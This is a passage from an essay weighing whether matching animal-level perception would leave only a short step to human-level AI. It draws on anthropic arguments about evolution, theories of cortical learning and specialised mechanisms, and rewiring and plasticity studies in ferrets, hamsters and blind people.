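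A more basic problem is that people can only look back on an evolutionary history that produced them. Shulman and Bostrom imagined two extreme cases, one where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, and another where it evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In either case, everyone who asks how likely it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so people may not be able to infer which case is true from its evolution on Earth.

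The same effect can hide how hard a particular step is. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from Hanson in which someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most attempts fail, and nobody hears about the failures. In one successful attempt, the locks took about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The last three look equally difficult, although the fifth lock takes 100 times as long as the third on average. A lock with an expected time of a million years would look much the same in a successful attempt. Likewise, if human intelligence depended on extraordinary luck, the time it took to evolve would not reveal this.

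The lock model also limits how much luck is likely in a short period. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than the Earth can support life. Hard steps tend to spread out over the time available, so several are unlikely to fall close together. Shulman and Bostrom inferred that there has very probably been at most one since the human line split from the chimpanzees'. But if there was even one, the short time since the split wouldn't show that the problem was easy.

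How much the objection matters depends on what people should infer from the fact that they exist, which philosophers haven't settled. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some relevant kind, and the mere existence of humans doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-indication assumption, they should favour theories on which more observers exist. This counts very strongly against theories that make intelligence extremely rare, and so removes most of the objection. But it also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who starts out giving any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers like them should become nearly certain that it does.

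Some evidence avoids this problem, because intelligent observers don't need to find that the same ability evolved more than once. Octopuses, crows and elephants each developed complex learning, memory and tool use separately from humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Shulman wrote in a set of slides that this level of intelligence therefore seems relatively easy to evolve, but that human intelligence might still be a hard step beyond it.

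Impressive animal intelligence evolved several times and human-level intelligence only once. If the animal part were harder, as Zador argues, one would naively expect the reverse. But this is only weak evidence against him. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the first species to reach human level may take over the niche and prevent others from following, as humans may have done. An ability can also evolve repeatedly and still take hundreds of millions of years each time.

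Even if we knew what was hard for evolution, we would know only part of what is hard for engineers. Natural selection can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, while an engineer may notice the problem and start again. The evolutionary timeline is some evidence that relatively little separates apes from people, but it is poor evidence of how many years of research it would take to get from a machine with a mouse's abilities to one with a person's.

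### The embodied Turing test

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues turned the argument into a research programme. They wrote that matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals could achieve "the bulk of the work in developing general AI", and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be considerably smaller. Their co-authors included LeCun, Hawkins and Marblestone. Hawkins believes in a common cortical algorithm and Zador stresses innate structure, so people can evidently reach this conclusion without agreeing on how the brain learns.

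They proposed an "embodied Turing test". A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes the embodied version if its behaviour can't be told from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The researchers suggested starting with worms and flies and working up through fish and rodents to primates. They thought that adapting a successful system to another species, perhaps even to humans, "may be straightforward", but gave no example of anyone doing this. They wrote in 2022 that no AI system was close to passing.

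A developer might also pass the test for one species with methods that suit only that species, as Deep Blue's suited only chess. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, proposed a stricter standard that would help with this. A model would have to match the animal's behaviour, and its internal activity would have to resemble the animal's brain activity as closely as one animal's brain activity resembles another's. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) still support the wider programme, arguing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that AI informed by neuroscience could improve the scope and efficiency of AI algorithms.

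LeCun is now the best-known advocate of building animal-level understanding first. He left Meta in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. The notes to a podcast interview with him, *EP20* (2025), summarise his view that the hardest problem in AI is to reach the intelligence of a dog, not a human. DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”* reports that he told the BBC in 2026 that no robot understands the physical world even as well as a rat does. He granted that large language models are very good at programming and mathematical problems, but said they are not a path even to animal-like intelligence because they can't deal with data from the real world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) also reports that he considers these models a dead end.

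LeCun's company is building "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next and use the predictions to choose actions. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on its tip, a good world model should predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he hopes that this approach could lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not within a year. He has a company to promote, and his forecast depends on results that the company hasn't yet produced. He and Zador differ about the means. LeCun compared intelligence to a cake whose bulk is learning without labels. Zador quotes this comparison but thinks the bulk is innate structure.

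### What good vision would be worth on this view

Zador's milestone is to match all of a mouse's abilities, including finding food, building a nest and coping with unfamiliar places. Vision is only part of that, so a system that recognised everything a mouse can see but couldn't use what it saw to get around would fall far short.

How the developer achieved the result also matters. Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name for training artificial networks as "supervised learning", because training has to supply what an animal gets from both evolution and its own experience. A network that starts almost blank and is trained on millions of pictures may end up with excellent vision but without the wiring rules that let a young animal learn other skills quickly. Zador's view gives little reason to expect its ability to carry over to walking, planning or language. He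 would expect more from a system whose starting structure also helped it learn other things. In his slides, compressed networks trained on small photographs of objects transferred well to photographs of house numbers. That fits the prediction, but both tasks involve recognising images, so it is a weak test of whether the structure would help with anything else.

Zador also believed that only a machine built much like a brain could match human abilities. A plane flies faster and farther than a bird, he wrote, but can't swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. The comparison is convincing if human-level AI has to reproduce everything people can do. It is less convincing for intellectual work alone, where a customer may care only about the result.

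## The case that the brain relies on many specialised mechanisms

Zador accepted that one standard circuit might serve the whole cortex, but Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) doubted this in *The atoms of neural computation*. Marcus was a psychologist at New York University, Dean worked at Google, and Marblestone later advised Karnofsky. They noted that after nearly forty years neuroscientists still hadn't agreed on whether the cortex has a single repeated circuit, either in its anatomy or in its function. They also saw little evidence that a uniform design could account for everything the cortex does in a simple mammal, let alone for language and abstract thought.

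They also argued from engineering that the deep networks of 2014, which resembled the proposed uniform cortex, recognised speech and images well but had made little progress with reasoning or language. This argument is weaker now, since even LeCun grants that large language models have become good at programming and mathematics, so the case for a varied cortex has to rest on biology.

### A cortex made of different building blocks

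Marcus, Marblestone and Dean proposed that the cortex contains many kinds of circuit, each performing an elementary operation that different skills can reuse. They compared these operations to the basic instructions of a microprocessor. In a companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), they listed ten candidates as a preliminary guess. Sensory areas might specialise in recognising patterns in stages. Motor areas might put actions in order and convert between coordinate systems, as when someone sees a cup and works out where to move their hand. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, might hold information for a few seconds and perform an operation called variable binding.

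Variable binding means tying a role, such as the subject of a sentence, to whatever fills it. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so a system that detects only which words are present can't tell them apart. One proposed mechanism represents every role and every filler as a list of numbers, carried by the activity of a group of neurons, and binds them by multiplication. In a toy version, "subject" is (1, −1, 1, −1) and "dog" is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying them entry by entry gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which stands for "dog as subject". Multiplying that result by the "subject" list gives back (1, 1, −1, −1), or "dog". The same circuit would work for "cat", or for a word that had never been a subject before.

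The model that Marcus and colleagues described uses longer lists and a more complicated kind of multiplication. They also described three rival mechanisms. In one, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex acts as the address of another part, so the brain can fetch or update whatever is stored there. Nobody knew which of the four, if any, the brain uses.

Evolution can produce such a family of circuits by duplicating a structure and then altering the copy. The original keeps doing its job, so the copy is free to change. Marcus and colleagues suggested that the circuits behind rhythmic movements such as walking may have diversified this way, and that cortical circuits could have done the same.

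Duplication would also explain why the cortex looks so uniform. The altered copies could keep the same six layers and cell shapes, and differ only in what the researchers called the "last mile" of wiring. Some cells might carry a molecular tag that makes them connect only to partners with a matching tag, while others that look identical might adjust their connections by Hebbian learning. The known genetic differences between areas make this plausible, but they don't establish that any two areas perform different operations because of their genes.

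If Marcus and colleagues are right, a system that matched a cat's vision would have the operations that sensory areas perform and perhaps a few others, such as the working memory a cat uses when it waits for a mouse to come out from behind a sofa. The system would probably still lack variable binding, much of the machinery for carrying out long sequences of steps, and anything that evolution added for language.

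### What infants seem to know

Some psychologists cite the behaviour of babies as evidence for specialised mechanisms. Elizabeth Spelke of Harvard is the best-known advocate of "core knowledge", the idea that infants start life with several separate systems for understanding the world. One system leads infants to expect objects to hold together, move along continuous paths and go on existing when out of sight. Others deal with number and with agents, meaning things that act towards goals.

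In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn reported a famous experiment that relied on infants' tendency to look longer at events they don't expect. Five-month-olds watched a hand put a doll on a small stage. A screen came up to hide it, and the infants saw the hand place a second doll behind the screen. The screen then dropped to reveal either two dolls or one, because an experimenter had secretly removed the other. The infants looked longer at the single doll. Another group saw two dolls at the start and watched the hand take one away, and they looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal two. A preference for more dolls, or for fewer, can't explain both results. In a further experiment, infants who had watched one doll join another looked longer at three dolls than at two, so they seemed to expect exactly two.

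Psychologists still argue about what this means. The infants may have been keeping track of individual dolls without doing anything like arithmetic, and some attempts to repeat the experiment failed. A five-month-old has also spent well over a thousand hours awake, which may be enough to learn that objects don't vanish. Newborns have had little time to learn, and they are already drawn to anything with the rough layout of an upright face. But this suggests only a crude detector, which is much less than knowledge of what people are like.

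Core knowledge would count against the idea that one algorithm learns everything, but it might add little to the distance between a cat's intelligence and a person's. Spelke and others believe that many animals share these systems, so a machine that matched an animal's understanding of what it sees would already have much of what they provide. An excellent image classifier would lack nearly all of it, since a still photograph shows very little about what happens to objects hidden behind a screen.

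### One way of training and many things to train for

The brain may have a powerful general learning method and still need specialised mechanisms. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, suggested that the brain may have a way of assigning credit across many layers that is about as powerful as backpropagation. But they thought evolution had given different parts of the brain different cost functions, the quantities that learning tries to reduce. One area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces errors in predicting visual input, and an area's cost function might change as a child grows.

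Neurons A and B learned different skills from different inputs. Neurons can also learn different skills from identical inputs if their cost functions differ. Suppose a neuron receives two independent signals, one jumpy and one slow. The jumpy signal has a variance of 4, and its successive values are unrelated. The slow signal has a variance of 1, and its successive values have a correlation of 0.9. Oja's rule in effect reduces the error in reconstructing the input, so it makes the neuron follow the jumpy signal, which varies more.

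Now suppose the neuron's output must have a variance of 1, and the cost is the average squared change in that output from one moment to the next. For a signal whose successive values have correlation r, this cost is 2(1 − r). The cost is 2 for the jumpy signal and 0.2 for the slow one, so the neuron learns to follow the slow one. A cost function like this would help an animal recognise objects, because an object usually stays in view for a while even when the light reaching the eye changes constantly.

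Marblestone and colleagues argued that generic learning without labels would miss some things that matter to people, because they have too little effect on the statistics of what a baby sees. Hands, for example, show what people are doing but take up little of most scenes. Shimon Ullman and his colleagues wrote a program that learned to recognise hands without labelled examples. Its built-in hand detector looked only for "mover" events, in which one moving thing makes another move. The program used these events to collect likely pictures of hands, from which it learned what hands look like even when they are still. It then used hands and faces together to learn where people are looking, assuming that people tend to look at hands.

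The program could do better than the crude detector that taught it. The detector's mistakes depend on motion, but the program could also use a hand's appearance and its position on the body. Once there are several ways of finding hands, each can correct the others. Marblestone and colleagues suspected that human brains use similar tricks, though in 2016 psychologists were still testing whether children rely on the same cues.

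Other animals provide clearer examples. Young indigo buntings memorise the pattern of the stars while still in the nest, long before they need it to migrate. In fruit flies, twenty types of dopamine neuron send training signals to separate compartments of a single brain region that learns about smells, and they train a different odour classifier in each. It is unknown whether the mammalian cortex receives a similar variety of training signals.

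Inherited cost functions would also ease the genomic bottleneck, because specifying what counts as success can take far less information than specifying the circuit that achieves it. But Marblestone and colleagues argued that a blank network would fail even with a good set of cost functions, and that the brain also needs specialised structures for storing memories and for sending information to the right place at the right time. They admitted that neuroscientists were far from knowing which abilities come from training and which from structure already in place.

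This proposal comes close to accepting premise 1 but still creates a difficulty for the argument about mammal-level vision. Even if one general way of training were responsible for most of what the cortex learns, a developer who found it by building a good visual system would still lack the cost functions for everything else, the order in which to apply them and the structures around the cortex.

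### Parts that learn and parts that steer

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, proposes that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through experience. This part includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, contains innate circuits that produce some behaviour directly and steer the learning parts with rewards and other signals. On this account, a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel skills partly because the squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts. Marblestone has adopted this division, and he calls it a remarkable synthesis in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*.

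Byrnes supports the division with an argument about vision. Mice instinctively flee from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a diving bird. The genome can't wire this instinct to the cells in the visual cortex that represent birds, because those cells acquire their roles through learning and may be in a different place in each mouse. The instinct needs a detector in a fixed position. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have a separate visual centre in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, which might otherwise seem redundant alongside the visual cortex.

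The boundary between construction and learning is less sharp than this suggests, because neurons start signalling to one another while the brain is still growing. It is therefore partly a matter of taste whether to attribute a circuit to construction or learning. Core knowledge is also hard to reconcile with a cortex that starts from nothing, because whatever infants know about objects would then have to come from the innate parts of the brain or be learned within a few months.

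In Byrnes's terms, a developer who had reproduced the visual cortex would have part of the learning system and none of the steering system. He thinks general intelligence probably requires a drive to explore, at least early in training, and perhaps a built-in tendency to attend to people and speech. Without that tendency, a curious learner might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. He doesn't think general intelligence requires human social instincts, since people with very different social instincts can all be highly intelligent.

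### What the rest of the brain learns

Byrnes's large learning system may itself contain several learning rules. In *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?* (1999), the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that each of these structures specialises in a method of learning rather than a kind of task. The basal ganglia and the cerebellum were thought of as movement centres, but evidence was accumulating that they also take part in thought.

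He assigned error-driven learning, usually called supervised learning, to the cerebellum. Each connection changes in proportion to

(target − output) × input.

In error-correcting learning, connections from active inputs get stronger if the output is too low and weaker if it is too high. The cerebellum's wiring suits this kind of learning unusually well. Each of its Purkinje cells receives about 200,000 inputs carrying information about the body and its movements, and a single "climbing fibre" that seems to signal errors, such as the slipping of an image across the retina when the eye moves wrongly. When the climbing fibre and one of the other inputs are active together, that input's connection weakens.

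Doya thought the basal ganglia learn from reward. Reward is a poorer teacher than an error signal, because it tells the learner how well things went without specifying what it should have done. It also often comes late. The standard solution is to learn a prediction V of future reward and to train on the error in that prediction:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t) − V(t − 1)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose an animal hears a tone at an unpredictable moment and gets juice worth 1 a step later, with γ set to 1 for simplicity. At first it predicts nothing, so δ is 0 at the tone and 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 at the juice. This error raises the prediction that follows the tone until the prediction reaches 1. The juice then produces no error, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the tone produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Neurons that release dopamine into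 the basal ganglia behave similarly, firing more when an animal receives an unexpected reward or notices a cue that a reward is coming.

Doya proposed that the cortex learns unsupervised, finding structure in its input without a teacher. For a single neuron, his equation for changing the connections is the same as Oja's rule, but he calculates the output differently, so that most neurons stay quiet. His scheme left out the hippocampus. Neuroscientists commonly suppose that the hippocampus learns quickly, sometimes from one experience, while the cortex learns slowly. Marblestone and colleagues describe evidence that one part of the hippocampus may keep similar memories apart and that another may recover a whole memory from a fragment. The hippocampus may also replay experiences so that the cortex can learn from them many times.

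Later accounts keep much of this picture but complicate it. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Introduction*, agrees with Doya that reward dominates in the basal ganglia and error in the cerebellum, but it rates error as the most important signal in the cortex too, with reward and self-organisation also contributing. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* calls the error-driven account of the cerebellum "classical", and lists as an open question whether different regions of it learn by different mechanisms. Bostan and Strick (2018), in *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum*, reviewed evidence of direct connections between the two structures, which researchers had thought communicated only through the cortex.

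If even the outline is right, a developer who copied only how the cortex learns to see would still need a way to choose actions by their consequences, a fast system for correcting movements and a memory for single events. A mouse has all three, so a developer who matched the whole animal, as Zador wanted, would face a much smaller gap. How much each mechanism matters depends on the task. After a surgeon removed much of both his hippocampi in 1953, Henry Molaison could still see and reason normally, but he couldn't form lasting memories of new events. A machine that couldn't form such memories might answer hard questions well but be almost useless as an employee.

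### Whether a list of mechanisms means a long wait

None of this shows that human-level AI is far off. Marblestone's rough guess was only about 20 mechanisms, and a list that short might not take long to find. Engineers already had versions of all three of Doya's learning methods when he wrote. By 2013 a program that played Atari games had combined a convolutional network for vision with learning from reward and a replay system inspired by the hippocampus. Marcus and colleagues thought this program didn't go far enough, because its designers had started from a single kind of task. The program still shows that developers can combine such parts before neuroscientists have fully explained them.

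Byrnes doesn't expect the steering parts to be a major obstacle either. A developer would need only the few that general intelligence requires, and he thinks a competent researcher might get them right after a couple of attempts, though he allows that it could be very hard. The main reason for caution is that the parts have to work together. Twenty mechanisms form 190 pairs, and even if most pairs hardly interact, a developer who knows how each mechanism works on its own may still have a lot of engineering to do.

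Developers may also not have to build the mechanisms, because networks sometimes learn them from data. Marcus and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory, seemed to have learned procedures that require variable binding. Its designers supplied the memory and a way of addressing it, but trained the network by a single general method. Marblestone and colleagues cited a similar result in which simple networks learned to weigh uncertain evidence largely in line with probability theory, although nobody had built in this ability.

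In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested whether a network could also learn core knowledge of objects by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. Much as Wynn had tested infants, they showed it possible and impossible events and measured its prediction error, which was usually higher for the impossible ones. Even versions trained on a week of video, far less than a five-month-old has seen, did better than chance. Evidence of innate knowledge in babies is therefore weak evidence that engineers must supply that knowledge by hand. The result doesn't show that infants learn about objects in the same way, since evolution may have built in what a network can learn.

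The same study gives some support to Marblestone's emphasis on cost functions. The successful network predicted the missing parts of a video in the form of an abstract description it had learned, while networks trained to predict individual pixels performed much closer to chance. The designers didn't have to build in the knowledge that objects persist, but they did have to choose the right thing for the network to predict. A choice that works for objects may not work for planning or for understanding other people.

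## What rewired animals and blind people show

In rewiring experiments, neuroscientists route nerves from one sense into brain regions that normally serve another. This is the closest they come to retraining an artificial neural network on new data. If the part of the cortex that handles sound can come to handle images, its machinery can't be suited only to sound. Ng based much of his case on these experiments, and studies of blind people seem to support the same conclusion. However, a single learning rule is only one of several ways to explain the results.

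### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Ferrets are born so early that the nerve fibres from their eyes are still settling into place. Most of these fibres normally end in the visual part of the thalamus or in the superior colliculus. In 1988 Mriganka Sur, Preston Garraghty and Anna Roe reported an operation on newborn ferrets that removed many of these destinations and cut off the auditory part of the thalamus from the ears. Some fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. The operation left the path from there to the primary auditory cortex, or A1, intact, so A1 still received its input through the usual fibres and only the signals they carried had changed.

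When the ferrets grew up, some cells in A1 responded to light. Some of these preferred edges at a particular angle or movement in a particular direction, as many cells in V1 do. In 1990 Roe, Sur and colleagues found that the rewired A1 contained an orderly map of the visual field. This was surprising because the visual field has two dimensions, while A1 normally maps sound frequency, which has one. In 1992 they compared single cells in rewired A1 with cells in normal V1. The two groups were about equally selective for angle and direction, but the A1 cells responded later and more weakly, and each covered a larger part of the scene.

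*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) examines whether the cells also arranged themselves as they do in V1. Neighbouring cells in V1 prefer similar angles, and the preferred angle changes gradually across the surface. The regions for all the angles meet like slices of a cake at scattered points called pinwheels. The researchers used 17 adult ferrets, six of them rewired, and mapped A1 in four of the six by measuring small changes in the light that active tissue reflects. They also injected a tracer at single spots to find which other patches of cortex were connected to those spots.

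| | Normal A1 | Rewired A1 | Normal V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to visual patterns (spikes per second) | no visual signal in the maps | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | none | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Connected patches per injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Individual cells in rewired A1 were as sharply tuned to angle as cells in V1, but the map of preferred angles was much cruder, with a quarter as many pinwheels, larger regions for each angle and a less regular layout. The connections within A1 had also changed, forming about as many patches as in V1, though the patches were larger and less evenly spaced. Sharma and colleagues concluded that incoming activity strongly influences how the cortex wires itself, but that something about the tissue limits the result.

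The input may explain part of the shortfall. Most retinal cells that reach rewired A1 are of a different type from those that supply V1, so even a perfectly general learner might have built a different map from their signals.

Rewiring also affected the links between the two halves of the brain. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, compared 16 rewired ferrets with normal animals and with four that were deafened but not rewired. Rewired ferrets lose their hearing as well as gain a visual input, and either change might have altered these links. The comparison with the deafened group showed that the visual input had an effect of its own.

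### Whether the ferrets saw or heard the light

An animal may have cells that respond to light and still be unable to use them to see. Georgia State University describes an older view that each sensory area produces only one kind of sensation, so activity in auditory cortex is always experienced as sound. This view fits the fact that people see flashes of light when they press on a closed eyelid.

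In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested the idea in a few ferrets with only one half of the brain rewired. Each half of the brain processes the opposite side of the visual field, so they could train each ferret through its normal half. It learned to go to one spout for a reward when it heard a sound and to another when it saw a light. The researchers then showed it a light that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferret went to the spout for lights, whereas it should have gone to the spout for sounds if activity in auditory cortex always felt like sound. Using the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also tell stripes of different widths apart, though they could not resolve stripes as fine as they could with the normal pathway.

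The test had only two answers, so it can't show what the ferrets experienced. A ferret might have chosen the light spout because the signal was unlike the sound it had learned, without seeing anything in the ordinary sense. But the ferrets treated the light as more like other lights than like a sound, which counts against fixed labels.

Later experiments found that the auditory pathway kept some of its original properties after rewiring. Sur's laboratory rewired mice and taught them that a light predicted a shock. They learned this faster than normal mice did, perhaps because the auditory thalamus has a direct route to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. The laboratory also found that chemical gradients already present in the auditory thalamus guided the arrangement of fibres from the eye, so some of the order in the new visual map may have come from the tissue rather than from experience.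 In 2012 Yu-Ting Mao and Pallas reported that when ferrets kept some of their hearing, the visual input to A1 made its responses to sound less precise.

### Hamsters and the touch cortex

Ng's other example, in which the cortex for touch learns to see, comes from hamsters. Frost and Métin (1985), in *Induction of functional retinal projections to the somatosensory system*, routed fibres from the eye to the part of the thalamus that normally handles touch. In 1989 they reported that, once the animals were adults, single cells in the touch cortex responded to light in definite parts of the visual field. The touch cortex contained the main functional types of cell found in normal visual cortex, in similar proportions and with comparable preferences for angle and direction. In 2000 Douglas Frost and other colleagues showed that hamsters with rewired auditory pathways could use them to guide their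 behaviour after losing the normal route from the eye to V1.

The reverse also happens. Izraeli et al. (2002) removed the eyes of newborn hamsters and found that sounds activated the visual parts of the brain, even though they had not operated on the auditory pathway.

Métin and Frost concluded that corresponding stages of the visual and touch pathways perform similar transformations on their inputs. Roe and colleagues also saw possible evidence of circuits common to different senses. Both conclusions point to a common computation, but Ng took the same experiments as evidence of a common learning rule. The experiments support Ng's reading only if the cortex acquired its visual abilities through experience. If every sensory area inherits a circuit that sharpens whatever pattern it receives, a new input could produce edge detectors with little learning.

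On either reading, the experiments replace one kind of perception with another. They don't test whether the tissue that learns to see could also learn to plan or speak, which anyone inferring the distance to human-level AI from mammal-level vision needs to know.

### Reading and language in the visual cortex of blind people

Blind people provide some evidence on language. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues used positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to study Braille readers who had lost their sight early in life. When these readers discriminated patterns by touch, their visual cortex, including V1, became more active. In sighted people doing similar tasks, it became less active. Touch that required no discrimination had no such effect in either group.

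A brain region can be active during a task without contributing to it, so in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the visual cortex of people who had gone blind early. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts the cortex beneath it. The blind participants made more mistakes in identifying Braille and raised Roman letters, and some reported that dots were missing or felt dots that weren't there. The same stimulation did not affect how well sighted people identified letters by touch. In a 1999 follow-up study, it did not disrupt reading in people who had lost their sight after the age of 14, which suggests that the change depends on blindness in childhood.

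Roy Hamilton and colleagues provided an independent check when they described a woman, blind from birth, who had read Braille fluently until a stroke damaged the visual cortex on both sides of her brain. She could still feel the dots but could no longer read them, so she had evidently needed her visual cortex to read Braille.

Even so, Braille has a good deal in common with vision, since both involve recognising shapes laid out in space. Language goes further. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging to record brain activity in people born blind while they listened to four kinds of speech:

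- ordinary sentences, which have both grammar and meaningful words
- lists of unconnected words, which have meaning but no sentence structure
- sentences made of invented words, which have structure but little meaning
- lists of invented words, which have neither

The left visual cortex responded most to ordinary sentences and least to lists of invented words, and the other two fell in between. The usual language areas show much the same pattern, so the response wasn't just a reaction to sound. In 2004, Amir Amedi and colleagues had already found that magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex made blind people worse at producing a suitable verb for a noun they heard, and that they made many errors of meaning.

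In blind people, brain tissue that would have handled edges and shapes seems to contribute to understanding sentences. This is probably the best evidence from brain plasticity for the step from perception to human intelligence. But the tissue is in a human brain, where language areas already work and can send it signals. The finding doesn't show that a cat's visual cortex could do the same, or that the human visual cortex could have learned language on its own.

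### Echoes, tongues and infrared light

Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two expert echolocators as they listened to recordings of clicks with and without the echoes. V1 was more active when the echoes were present, but the auditory cortex was not. Liam Norman and Thaler later found that V1 in expert echolocators had a rough map of where sounds came from, laid out much like the map of the visual field in sighted people.

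Sighted adults can also acquire a response to echoes in V1, at least to some extent, so a lifetime of blindness isn't required. In 2024 Norman and Thaler, with Tom Hartley, reported on 12 blind and 14 sighted people who had trained in echolocation for ten weeks. Across the two groups, V1 responded more to echoes after the training.

Other people have learned to "see" by touch. In one device, a camera sends a coarse image to a grid of electrodes on the tongue, and the user learns to recognise shapes from the tingling. Maurice Ptito, Ron Kupers and colleagues trained people for a week to judge the orientation of patterns this way. Blindfolded sighted people and people born blind both learned the task, but after training it activated the visual cortex only in the blind group. When the researchers then stimulated the visual cortex magnetically, some of the trained blind people felt tingling on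 their tongues. As with the ferrets, the sensation seems to have depended on where the cortex had been getting its signals.

These skills show that people can learn to use a familiar kind of information through an unfamiliar channel. A critic of Cannell argued that a fair test of general learning would need an entirely new sense, one that none of the animal's ancestors had. In 2013 Eric Thomson, Rafael Carra and Miguel Nicolelis came close to such a test with rats, which can't see infrared light. They fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and connected it to electrodes in the whisker area of its cortex. The stronger the infrared light, the faster the electrodes pulsed. At first the rats rubbed their faces, as if something had touched them. Within about a month they were sweeping their heads from side to side to find infrared sources that marked a reward. That area of the cortex still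 responded to the whiskers.

Rats have no reason to have an inherited programme for infrared light, so such a programme can't explain this. But they could have learned what a stronger or weaker buzz meant without any major change in how the whisker cortex works. To find the source, they only needed to turn in whichever direction made the buzz stronger.

### Growing up with half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy. In 1975 Aaron Smith and Oscar Sugar described a man who at age five had lost the left half, which normally handles most language. As an adult he had above-average intelligence, a college degree and a steady job.

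His recovery was exceptional, but larger studies have also found that one half of the brain can do a lot. In 2022 Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues tested word and face recognition in people who had the operation in childhood. Adults normally rely more on the left half to recognise words and more on the right to recognise faces. The patients averaged above 80% on both tasks whichever half they had kept, although they were less accurate than people with whole brains.

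These cases are weaker evidence for a general learner than they first appear. The two halves of the brain are near mirror images, and both already take part in language in young children. Elissa Newport and colleagues studied people who had suffered a large stroke in the left half around the time of birth. Their language had developed in the right-half regions that mirrored the usual ones, not in whatever healthy cortex was available. If all cortex were interchangeable, it is hard to see why language would develop there, unless those regions' connections make them the best place for it.

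### Makin and Krakauer's objection

Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, argued in 2023 that scientists had misread much of this evidence. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), they re-examined ten classic studies and concluded that the brain had drawn on abilities present since birth. They accept that people recover and learn new skills, but deny that a cortical area takes on a function unrelated to what it could already do.

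In a famous experiment in the 1980s, Michael Merzenich and colleagues amputated a monkey's finger, and the patch of cortex that had served it began to respond to the neighbouring fingers. The patch for one finger normally responds weakly to its neighbours as well, but the stronger signal from its own finger hides that response. Removing the finger could reveal the existing response, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that the neighbouring fingers took over the patch.

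Something similar may be true of the ferrets. Jennifer Bizley and colleagues found in 2007 that about 15% of the cells they recorded in the primary auditory areas of normal ferrets had some non-auditory input. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* describes cells in normal ferrets that respond to sound, to light or to both. *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes* reports that tracers have revealed direct inputs to ferret auditory cortex from several visual areas, including primary visual cortex. Sharma and colleagues detected no visual activity in the A1 of two normal ferrets, but their method measured the combined activity of many cells and could have missed a scattered minority that responded to light.

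Rewired ferrets develop much more than the weak visual input found in normal animals. They have a map of visual space, regions arranged by preferred angle, and altered connections within the cortex. Latent inputs might have helped these develop, but calling the whole arrangement latent would stretch the term to cover almost anything a cortex can learn.

Makin and Krakauer also stress that this kind of rewiring doesn't happen on its own. Surgeons moved the ferrets' nerves, so the experiments can't show that the brain reorganises itself after an injury. However, *Aberrant retinal projections in congenitally deaf mice* (Hunt et al., 2005) reports abnormal connections from the eyes in mice that were born deaf and had no surgery. Whether rewiring happens naturally matters little to the one learning algorithm hypothesis, which concerns what cortex can learn from a given input. An artificial input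 can test that.

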